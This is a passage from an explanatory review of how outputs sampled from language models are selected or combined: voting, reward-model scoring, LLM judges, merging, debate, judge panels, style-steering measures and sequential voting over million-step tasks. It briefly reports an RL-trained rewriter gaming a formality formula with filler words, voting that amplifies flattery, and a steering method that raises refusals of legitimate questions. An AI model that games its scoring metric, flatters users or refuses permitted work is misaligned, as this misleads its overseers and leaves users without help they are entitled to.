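This is 30% for one sample, 96% for ten, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. As the number of samples grows, the top-scoring answer is eventually one that the scorer has overrated. Komiyama and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025) on this risk and note that majority voting avoids it. Under majority voting, an answer that appears once in a thousand samples gets only one vote, however highly a scorer would rate it.

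Learned scorers can do worse than a majority vote even with few samples. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) compared the two on four mathematics contests with 30 problems each. They drew eight samples per problem from small Qwen3 models and scored them with AceMath-72B, a reward model for mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, choosing the sample with the highest score averaged 58.6%, barely above the 57.8% of a single sample, while a majority vote averaged 65.3%. The scorer did better than the vote, by 16.0% to 12.4%, for Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off, where the right answer was rarely the most common one.

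Weighting the votes by reward score did even worse than best-of-8 for Qwen3-8B, averaging 56.0%, less than a single sample. This is odd because the method combines two others that each beat a single sample. One possible cause is negative scores, which would make extra votes count against an answer.

### A language model as the judge

Where no exact check exists, a general language model can compare the candidates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had a judge model rank sets of eight candidates by their reasoning, using 81,390 sets from 16,278 questions. They then held a weighted vote in which the candidate in position i of the ranking had the weight

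w_i = (k − i)ᵗ

where k is the number of candidates. Setting t to zero gives a plain vote, and higher values give the judge more influence. The plain vote scored 63.8%, the judge's first choice scored 69.0%, and the weighted votes with t from 2 to 4 scored about 70.9%. The ranking and the vote counts therefore each contained information that the other lacked.

The way Ji and colleagues generated the candidates may exaggerate the benefit of judging. To get varied reasoning, they asked the model in each prompt to consider a particular option, and they rotated that option from sample to sample. With reasoning off, a model might often argue for whichever option its prompt named, which would spread the votes across the options. This may be why a vote over 16 answers from the model Mimo v2.5 without reasoning scored only 20.3%, while the judge raised the score to 57.7%. With reasoning on, the vote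 scored 61.8% and the judge 64.8%. This three-point gain is probably a better guide to what a judge adds to ordinary samples.

The judge's advantage also depended on the number of candidates. In the main experiment, its first choice beat the vote by 13.5 points with two candidates, where a vote is no better than a single sample. With 14 or 16 candidates, the two methods did not differ detectably. In sets of 16, the vote scored 8.2 points higher when at least a quarter of the candidates were right, and the judge scored 20.8 points higher when fewer were.

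The judge was least reliable on the hardest questions, ranking a right candidate above a wrong one less than half the time where right answers were rarest. Its reliability rose with the answering model's success rate on the question, even when every set contained exactly two right and six wrong candidates. So when a model rarely gets a question right, its wrong reasoning seems to be harder to tell from its right reasoning.

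### Merging candidates into a new answer

A merging call reads all the candidates and writes a new answer, whereas a judge can only choose one of them. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to merge answers, rewarding it whenever its final answer was right. The prompt contained the problem and eight attempted solutions, with instructions to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas.

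The mix of training examples mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on sets of answers in which the majority was wrong, it scored 64.2% on AIME 2024, hardly better than the untrained model's 63.6%. Adding some sets in which the majority was right raised the score to 70.7%.

The table shows average accuracy over the four contests, in percent. The same 1.7-billion-parameter model did the merging in every row.

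| Source of the eight candidates | One sample | Majority vote | Untrained merging | Trained merging | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | 33.0 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 57.8 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 7.9 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 |

The merging call generated about a third as many tokens as one solution from the 1.7B model with reasoning on, so in that row merging took few more tokens than voting over the same eight candidates. Merging eight candidates also beat voting over 16 on three of the four contests. This comparison leaves out the compute used for training and for reading the candidates.

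Zhao and colleagues also give an example in which every candidate was wrong and the trained model still found the right answer, 510. They describe this as combining useful strategies from the candidates. But in its reasoning, the model calculates the result itself and then comments on the unexpected mismatch with the candidates' answers, so it might have found the answer just as easily without them.

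*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) tested this possibility by giving the same model another attempt with no candidates in the prompt. The experiment used an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, sets of four candidates and 60 contest problems.

| Right candidates in the set | Merging | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
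| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, merging sometimes succeeded, but a fresh attempt succeeded almost twice as often. When exactly one candidate was right, merging did best, though its lead over a fresh attempt wasn't statistically clear. When two or more were right, a vote scored higher than merging and didn't need another call, but the difference in scores could be due to chance. A user can't tell which case applies, so the best method depends on how common each case is.

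Wrong candidates seem to lower accuracy partly because the model relies on them instead of working through the problem itself. When every candidate was wrong, the model wrote about 1,700 tokens on average when merging and about 8,300 when solving the problem afresh. On AIME, 84.5% of the wrong merged answers matched one of the candidates, compared with 37.1% of the wrong fresh answers. But giving the model solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16.4 points, so the long prompt or the merging instructions may also contribute.

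Models can combine partial results when no single candidate contains the full answer. In a constructed task, the answer was the sum of two values, and each value appeared in a different wrong candidate. Merging the candidates scored 76.7%, while a fresh attempt scored zero.

The last row of Zhao and colleagues' table fits this pattern. When the candidates came from the 1.7B model with reasoning off, trained merging scored 19.9%. That beat the vote, but the same base model scored 33.0% in a single attempt with reasoning on, so solving each problem from scratch would have been better than reading eight weak solutions.

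### Repeated merging

A single merging call may rely too heavily on the candidates it happens to get. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) repeated the merging. Their method starts with 16 solutions. At each step, the model writes 16 new ones, each based on four drawn at random from the current 16. After ten steps, the software returns one of the final solutions at random.

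They compared this with a majority vote that used the same number of model calls. Accuracy is in percent, with Qwen3-4B as the model:

| Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Merging once | Merging in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025, another maths contest | 27.2 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 47.6 |
| Reasoning games | 53.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 69.0 |
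| SuperGPQA, multiple choice | 41.9 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 47.4 |

Merging uses more tokens than voting for the same number of calls, because every merging call also takes four earlier solutions as input. But the winner of a vote over 160 samples has usually stopped changing long before the last sample, so giving voting more tokens would probably not have let it match merging on the two contests.

The rounds mostly spread correct answers that the first samples already contained. On the contests, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool stayed roughly constant, while the share of correct solutions in the pool rose towards that level. A larger starting pool therefore raised the limit on accuracy, but correct answers took more rounds to spread through it.

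Merging also works where answers can't be matched for a vote, such as on programs. On a set of coding problems, repeated merging raised accuracy from 49.6% to 56.7%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%.

Training a model to produce single answers can make it worse at merging several. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B did worse than the original model with repeated merging on four of five benchmarks. When the training data included merging prompts, it did better than the original on four of five.

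### Mixtures of models

In mixture-of-agents, a related design, several different models answer the question, then a strong model reads all the answers and writes an improved one, which can feed into another round. Self-MoA replaces the different models with repeated samples from the best one. Chen, Li and colleagues found that Self-MoA often outperforms the mixed version, because adding weaker models lowers the quality of the answers the strong model reads.

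In Chen's own test of models with similar accuracy, however, three different models beat three samples from the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated samples of one model. The different models won in all 60 random divisions of the data, by 1 to 5 points. Self-MoA is therefore the safer choice only when one model is clearly more accurate than the others.

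Whether to vote or merge within a mixture depends on the type of answer. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents*, the best merging set-ups beat several kinds of vote on AIME and MMLU-Pro. On a benchmark with only two possible answers, voting did about as well.

### Debate compared with voting

In a debate, several copies answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for two or more rounds. The software then takes a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much the discussion adds, using five copies of each of two small models on seven benchmarks.

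| Model | One copy | Best debate set-up | Vote without debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote used five answers per question and the debates used at least ten more, so giving both methods the same number of answers would have favoured the vote further. For Qwen, though, the whole gap came from one arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Their averages on the other six benchmarks were almost identical. For Llama, the vote still led by about two points without the arithmetic test.

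Choi and colleagues explain the lack of benefit with a simple model of belief. Suppose a copy gives 6 units of weight to the right answer and 4 to a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five answers from copies like itself and adds one unit for each. On average three of the five are right, so the expected belief is

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%

The belief may rise or fall in any one debate, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

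Debate could make the final vote worse under this model. If five independent copies are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate led all five to agree without changing their average accuracy, they would no longer be independent, and the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

The argument assumes that copies count each other's answers without judging the reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) showing that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected belief in the right answer rises if copies give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. According to *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), training models to criticise each other's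 answers can have a similar effect. These proofs identify conditions under which debate works but don't show that ordinary models meet them, and Althoubi's results suggest that confidence is often a poor guide to correctness.

Experiments with matched budgets mostly find no advantage for debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three small models with a vote over nine independent samples. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks, but it didn't beat the vote on any of them, and it scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on a common-sense test. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because each copy reread the discussion.

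A committee of model copies did slightly better than a vote in Ji and colleagues' tests on 2,450 medical questions. Five copies answered, reviewed each other's work and revised their answers, and a judge then gave the final answer. The committee scored 42.2%, compared with 41.1% for a five-answer vote and 39.9% for a single answer, but it used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one copy had the right one, the committee still returned the most common answer 73% of the time. Forcing longer discussions of up to six rounds brought no consistent improvement.

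Debate may work better between different models than between copies of the same one. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams corrected 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models corrected 42.9%. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found larger gains where the first answers left more room for improvement, which suggests that debate, like repeated merging, depends on at least one model starting with the right answer.

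### Panels of judges

People also use several models as judges, hoping that their biases will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Putting this into Kish's formula for the effective number of samples gives

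9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, so the last four added very little. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The panel scored 72.0%, 4.5 points better than the average judge but practically the same as the best one (71.8%). On two other sets of language questions and a test of picking the better of two responses, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A panel is still a sensible choice for someone who can't tell which judge is best. The result also shows why the effective number of votes predicts accuracy poorly, since two equally good voters who settle ties with a coin flip would be no more accurate than one.

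Some of the shared errors may be differences over what the labels mean. In more than half of the cases where all nine judges were wrong, they called something a contradiction when most people hadn't. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the test of paired responses had clearer right answers and an equally low effective number of votes, 1.99.

More complex ways of counting the votes hardly helped. One method weighted each judge by its measured accuracy, and another estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges. Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would be if the judges' errors were independent. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between that estimate and the panel's actual accuracy on any of the four tests. Removing a judge sometimes worked better. The panel's accuracy rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors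 closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

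## Steering style and behaviour in free text

Developers often write prompts to control tone, length, role or conduct. A company may want its chatbot to give short, friendly replies and to decline questions about other firms' products. If the company samples fifty replies to one customer, probably no two will match word for word, so software can't choose one by majority vote. It can instead pick the reply that most resembles the others, or the one that a scoring rule rates highest. Picking by resemblance makes the output more typical of the model, while picking by score can bring out behaviour that the model rarely shows.

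### Picking the most typical reply

The simplest substitute for a vote is to ask the model which answer agrees best with the rest. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put eight sampled answers into one prompt and told the model to select the most consistent. In one example, each answer is a different list of names, and the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

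On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised PaLM 2-L's share of truthful answers from 62.9% for a random sample to 67.7%, and GPT-3.5's from 80.6% to 82.5%. On school mathematics, it nearly matched an ordinary vote with eight samples but got worse with 16, perhaps because the model counts less reliably in a long prompt.

For summaries of government reports, detail was a better selection criterion than consistency. Chen and colleagues scored the summaries by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a summary written by an expert. A random sample scored 38.5, the most consistent one 40.2, and the one the model rated most detailed 42.4. The expert summaries averaged about 500 words, so part of the gain from 40.2 to 42.4 may come from picking longer text.

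A cheaper approach compares the replies as vectors. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, add six trained tokens to the end of each reply and average the model's internal vectors at those positions. Training pulls the vectors of replies with the same answer together and pushes the others apart. If S_ij is the cosine similarity between replies i and j, each of the N replies gets the score

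w_i = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ exp(S_ij / 0.5), summed over the other replies j

and the software returns the reply with the highest score.

The exponential affects which kind of typical reply is selected. Suppose that among ten replies, A has a similarity of 0.9 to four others and 0.1 to the remaining five, while B has a similarity of 0.5 to all nine. A plain average selects B, a compromise between different styles, by 0.50 to 0.46. The exponential selects A by 3.4 to 2.7 because A belongs to a close group. A reply unlike all the others is rejected under either rule, however good it is. *ModeX* (2026) reaches a similar result by repeatedly splitting the replies into two groups, keeping the larger one, and returning its most central member.

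Oh and Lee also checked how often each method picks a reply from the largest group, using GPT-4.1 to identify that group for long answers. Their method did so 92.4% of the time. Universal self-consistency, which asks the model to choose the most consistent reply, did so 79.6% of the time, barely more than the 76% expected from a random pick.

Finding the largest group more reliably didn't make the answers much better. On long-answer tasks, Oh and Lee's method beat universal self-consistency by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on average. With Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA it did worse, at 48.8% against 50.6%, even though it picked from the largest group more often. In universal self-consistency the model selects the answer itself, and it may have judged truth as well as agreement. The vector method's clearest advantage is speed, since it added less than 1% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18%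 for universal self-consistency.

### How different are the samples?

Choosing among replies can't help much if they are nearly the same. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They drew up to 64 samples for each prompt, grouped them by meaning, and returned the most central member of the largest group. On mathematics problems this raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points. On 120 open-ended prompts, such as requests for ideas or advice, it added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale scored by GPT-4o mini. Even that slightly overstates the gain, because it is the best result across several sample sizes.

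For the prompt "Should I buy a horse?", all 64 samples opened the same way and differed only in which considerations they listed. In the median case, the largest group of similar replies contained 97% of the samples from Qwen2.5-3B after training to follow instructions, compared with 38% before that training. Ahmed and Elafifi give eight samples per prompt, but with eight the median could be 94% or 100%, not 97%, so the two figures probably come from different numbers of samples. That difference can't explain the whole gap, which is too wide. The grouping also counts replies with a shared layout as similar even if their advice differs, so the true variety may be somewhat greater.

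Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the replies more varied but also worse. The score for a single reply fell by 0.81 points, and selecting among the replies recovered only 0.17 points.

Larger models also give repetitive responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to one request was above 0.8, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82, so including more models in a pool may add less variety than expected.

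Unrelated requests are a weak comparison, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The share exceeding 0.8 among all same-request pairs in the original study was still two to three times as high, so the repetition is real but smaller than the first comparison implied. Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the same requests are.

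Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them involved a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

Changing the prompt may be a better source of variety than raising the temperature. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for an unexpected metaphor in the voice of a poet, or told the model to avoid what most models would write, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But those shares exclude responses without an identifiable main idea, which rose from 20% to around 40% of all responses. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and nobody measured the quality of the metaphors.

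The output format also affects how much answers vary. A developer who wants to count opinions or recommendations may ask for a structured format such as JSON, which software can read easily. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that answers vary less in such formats than in ordinary chat.

### Measuring whether a rewrite hits its target

To test how well a prompt controls style, a researcher needs a way to measure the distance between the text a user asked for and the text the model wrote. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did this for rewriting, using four attributes that a program can compute:

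- reading difficulty, from the length of sentences and words
- formality, from the mix of parts of speech
- variety of vocabulary
- length in words

Chang and colleagues rescaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1, so each text is a point with four coordinates. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the target and ẑ the model's rewrite. The steering error is the straight-line distance from ẑ to z*, which they split into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change from z₀ to z*. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the movement at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the total movement from z₀ to ẑ.

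For example, suppose a user wants to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.2 to 0.6 and keep its formality at 0.5, but the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.8. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the increase in difficulty fell a quarter short of the one requested. The side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or 0.71, because formality rose as much as difficulty did.

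The main test used 64 source texts from news, social media, novels and written recaps of television episodes. Each text had 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 text-goal pairs. Each goal required changes to three of the four attributes. The prompt described these changes in plain words, using "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The scoring used the same coarse steps so that the model wouldn't lose points because those words are vague.

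The median steering error was 0.429 for GPT-4.1 and 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.770 for random targets. An error of 0.43 is equivalent to missing each of the four attributes by about a fifth of its range. Larger and newer models judged the size of a change better, but side effects stayed high. Llama-3.3-70B's median side-effect score was 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. A move in a random direction would typically score about 0.91.

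Many of the side effects came from attributes that usually go together. When users asked for harder text, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when the request changed them in opposite directions.

Some of this error may be unavoidable. Chang and colleagues assume a good writer could reach every target, but some combinations may be impossible without changing what the text says. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

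### Prompting, selection and training compared

Chang and colleagues tried several prompts for the small Llama-3.1-8B, including ones that asked for step-by-step planning, gave specific editing advice or told the model to change nothing else. Removing that last instruction and adding the editing advice reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. None of the prompts reduced the side effects much.

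These were all sensible prompts that a person might write, and a wider search might find stronger ones. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for instructions unrelated to the task. The prompts it found were usually better than a direct command at making models choose the first option or give an even number. Nobody has tried such a search on the rewriting task.

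Best-of-N helped more. With four samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, better than a single answer from GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of samples reduced the error by at most 0.031, so the median error with 128 samples can't have been below about 0.25.

The experiment scored each rewrite by its true steering error, measured against the exact target, and kept the closest one. The result is therefore the most that selection could achieve with these samples. A developer could do the same for word count or reading level, which a program can measure. For warmth or tact, they would need a learned scorer, which might rate some bad replies too highly.

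Reinforcement learning uses the same score during training instead of at every request. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on a simpler task with two attributes, difficulty and formality, where most requests were to change only one of them. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests on new texts.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
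| One answer | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| One answer after training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The trained model had a much lower steering error than the best of 128 samples, but slightly more side effects. The untrained model's low side-effect score is partly misleading because the model returned the source text unchanged, and so without side effects, for 13% of the requests. The trained model never did this.

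Training took about 144 GPU-hours, and a best-of-128 run over a whole test set took up to eight. Roughly 18 such runs, or a few tens of thousands of rewrites, would therefore use as much GPU time as training.

Optimising a formula can also produce text that scores better on the formula than it would with a reader. Asked to make a news story much less formal, the trained model wrote that a singer was "totally getting roasted" and filled the text with "like" and "you know". The formality measure counts parts of speech, and adverbs and interjections lower the score. The filler also lengthened the sentences, so the other formula rated the text as harder to read.

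### How far selection can move behaviour

A behaviour that appears in a single sample with probability q = 1% has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in N = 128 samples, by the coverage formula 1 − (1 − q)^N. Using a scorer that reliably recognises the behaviour to choose among those samples can therefore raise its frequency from one in a hundred replies to most of them.

Requests with several conditions are harder to satisfy. If a model gets each of four attributes right in 20% of its samples, and the attributes are independent, only 0.16% of samples get all four right. A set of 128 samples would have a 19% chance of containing at least one such sample.

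There is also a limit on how much best-of-N can change the distribution of outputs as a whole. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the share that score below a given one. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has a value of u with density N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 samples must all score lower. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is then

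∫ N u^(N−1) × ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The formula is exact if no two outputs have the same score. Ties can only make the divergence smaller, so it is an upper limit for any scorer. It gives 0.64 nats for four samples, 1.84 for 16 and 3.86 for 128. For large N, each doubling adds about 0.69.

A prompt can move the distribution much further than best-of-N can. Suppose a model answers an English question in French once in a million samples. Telling it to answer in French makes a French answer nearly certain, which takes a shift of at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Best-of-N would need about 2.7 million samples to match that shift. The density above is never more than N, so the best of 128 can make an output at most 128 times as likely as before, and French would still appear at most about once in 8,000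 replies.

Selection is therefore most useful for behaviour that a prompt can already produce, but not reliably. It also can't convey what the user wants unless the scorer has information that the prompt left out, as in the rewriting test, where the scorer used the exact target.

### Voting removes what is rare

Voting and its substitutes have the opposite effect on behaviour. If 10% of a model's replies have some property and software goes with the majority of 25 samples, the result has that property about once in six million times. This helps when the property is an insult or an invented refund policy, but does harm when it is an original idea or a warning that most replies leave out.

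The voting rule depends only on how often a behaviour occurs, so if a model flatters the user in most of its replies, voting makes the flattery more common. Anyone using voting to improve a chatbot's behaviour has to know that the good behaviour is already the usual one.

Discarding the less common replies also removes many that people would have accepted. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), at least two of the three participants accepted two or more different responses for 79.4% of the 107 prompts. With only three judges, some responses would pass that test by chance, but a rule that returns only one response would drop all the other acceptable ones.

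The loss of variety adds up over many users. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a metaphor about time, and each sample has an 80.5% chance of involving a river. With one sample each, about 195 people get something else. If the software draws nine samples for each person and returns one from the larger group, river or non-river, only about 18 people get something else. Each person may be satisfied with their answer, and none can see that the answers as a group have become more alike. Ahmed and Elafifi warn of this effect on questions where reasonable people disagree, although the samples in their tests were already so similar that selection removed little variety.

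A developer can also use the samples to avoid the typical answer. The tool in *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) draws 12 samples to estimate the consensus and shows it as a zone on a map. The user moves a slider to push new text away from that zone. Text far from the consensus isn't necessarily good, so the user still has to judge the result.

### When the default assistant resists the prompt

Some roles conflict with the helpful, knowledgeable manner that models learn in training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told Qwen-2.5-14B to act as a student who is weak at mathematics. It still got 91% of the GSM8K school problems right, compared with 92.5% when playing a strong student. Other models were easier to steer into the weak role, in which Llama-3.1-8B scored 43% and Olmo-3.1-32B only 19%.

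A majority vote would make the model's default style even more common wherever it is already the most common style among the samples, but a scorer could pick out the occasional sample that stays in character.

Dong and colleagues instead change how the model picks each token. They run it with two system prompts, one describing the role and one describing an ordinary assistant, and combine the raw token scores:

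z = z_role + α × (z_role − z_default)

Each token's new probability is proportional to p_role^(1+α) / p_default^α. This combines two differently prompted copies by amplifying the difference between them, whereas a prompt ensemble would average them. Suppose a token that fits the role has a probability of 20% under the role prompt and 10% under the default, and the only other token has probabilities of 80% and 90%. With α = 2, the first token's probability rises from 20% to 56%. Averaging the two copies would lower it to 15%.

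At α = 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's score as a weak student fell from 91% to 11%. The model got most of the problems wrong, but the score doesn't show whether it made the mistakes a real student would. Its score as a strong student also fell, to 75.5%, so the method damaged ability that it was supposed to keep in that role.

A similar trade-off appeared when Dong and colleagues gave models a narrow job, such as medical assistant, and asked them questions outside it. With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 18% of the outside questions. At α = 1 it refused 61%, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99% to 73%. Dong and colleagues describe this acceptance rate as stable or rising, but in their results it fell for all five models. The method also needs the model's raw token scores, so people who use a model only through a chat window can't apply it.

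## Voting in stages: stopping rules and long tasks

Most of the votes described so far used a fixed number of samples. Software can also keep sampling until one answer is far enough ahead of the others, which takes few calls when the samples agree and more when the vote is close. In a long task, where one mistake can ruin everything after it, the software can vote this way at every step.

### Waiting for a lead

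Suppose a question has two possible answers, each vote is independently right with probability p, and sampling stops when one answer leads by k votes. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Switching every vote to the other answer produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, which has probability (1 − p)^(j+k) × p^j.

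The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever j is, so the right answer is that many times as likely to win. One of the two answers is certain to get the lead eventually, which gives

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.6 and a lead of k = 3, the right answer wins 77% of the time. The average number of votes is k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1), where P is the probability that the right answer wins, which gives 8.1 votes here. A fixed-size vote needs 13 samples to be equally accurate. As in Condorcet's theorem, p has to be above one half for a larger lead to improve accuracy. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of 3 and only 12% with a lead of 5.

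### A million steps in a row

Now suppose a task has 1,048,575 steps, a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and a single error ruins the result.

| Lead required | Chance of an error at one step | Chance of no errors at all | Average votes per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
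| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from 3 votes to 4 takes a third more calls and makes success nearly certain instead of unlikely. Each further vote added to the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

This works only if the software votes on small pieces. If one call had to produce 1,000 steps, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 tries, and two calls would almost never match.

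### MAKER

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER on this principle and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk can move at a time, and it can never go on top of a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When Shojaee and colleagues (2025) had models write out whole solutions, the models often succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero as the number of disks grew.

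MAKER makes separate calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a short method for finding the next move. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move with another disk. The model answers with a move and the resulting position, and the software counts two answers as equal only if both parts match. When one answer leads by 3 votes, the software puts its position into the prompt for the next move.

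The software also rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without counting it as a vote, and draws another. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, because the model's reasoning often became confused and circular. The published code for this filter also partly checks the content. It requires the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, but would still accept an illegal move.

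Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of reasoning before answering. In a trial on a sample of steps, the model was wrong 0.22% of the time. At that error rate, requiring a lead of 3 votes gives about a 99% chance of a perfect solution, according to the formula. They projected that the full run would cost about $3,500. The run got every move right.

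Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes at each step, but one step took 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers at that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one, and so put disk 13 on top of disk 2. Both gave the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so they counted as different answers. Requiring the positions to match therefore also split the wrong votes, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

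### Why the puzzle suited voting

The prompt gave the model a complete method, so it never had to work out a plan. Each step had exactly one right answer, which independent samples could match word for word, and each call needed only the current position and the previous move. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article by Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and names planning as the next goal. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can stay reliable over a very long task.

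The result also depended on there being no step that the model usually got wrong. If the model got just one of the million steps wrong 60% of the time, voting until one answer led by 3 would choose the wrong answer at that step 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 would raise that to 98%. The average error rate would hardly change, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for steps that the model repeatedly gets wrong by running it twice on the same 10,000 steps. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would have had about 22 errors, but no step was wrong in both. That is good evidence that most errors were random, but the full task has a hundred times as many steps, so the sample could easily have missed a few that the model repeatedly gets wrong. In the full run, when the software counted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on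 more steps than expected. Rejecting those answers removed some of these repeated errors.

### Tasks with harder steps

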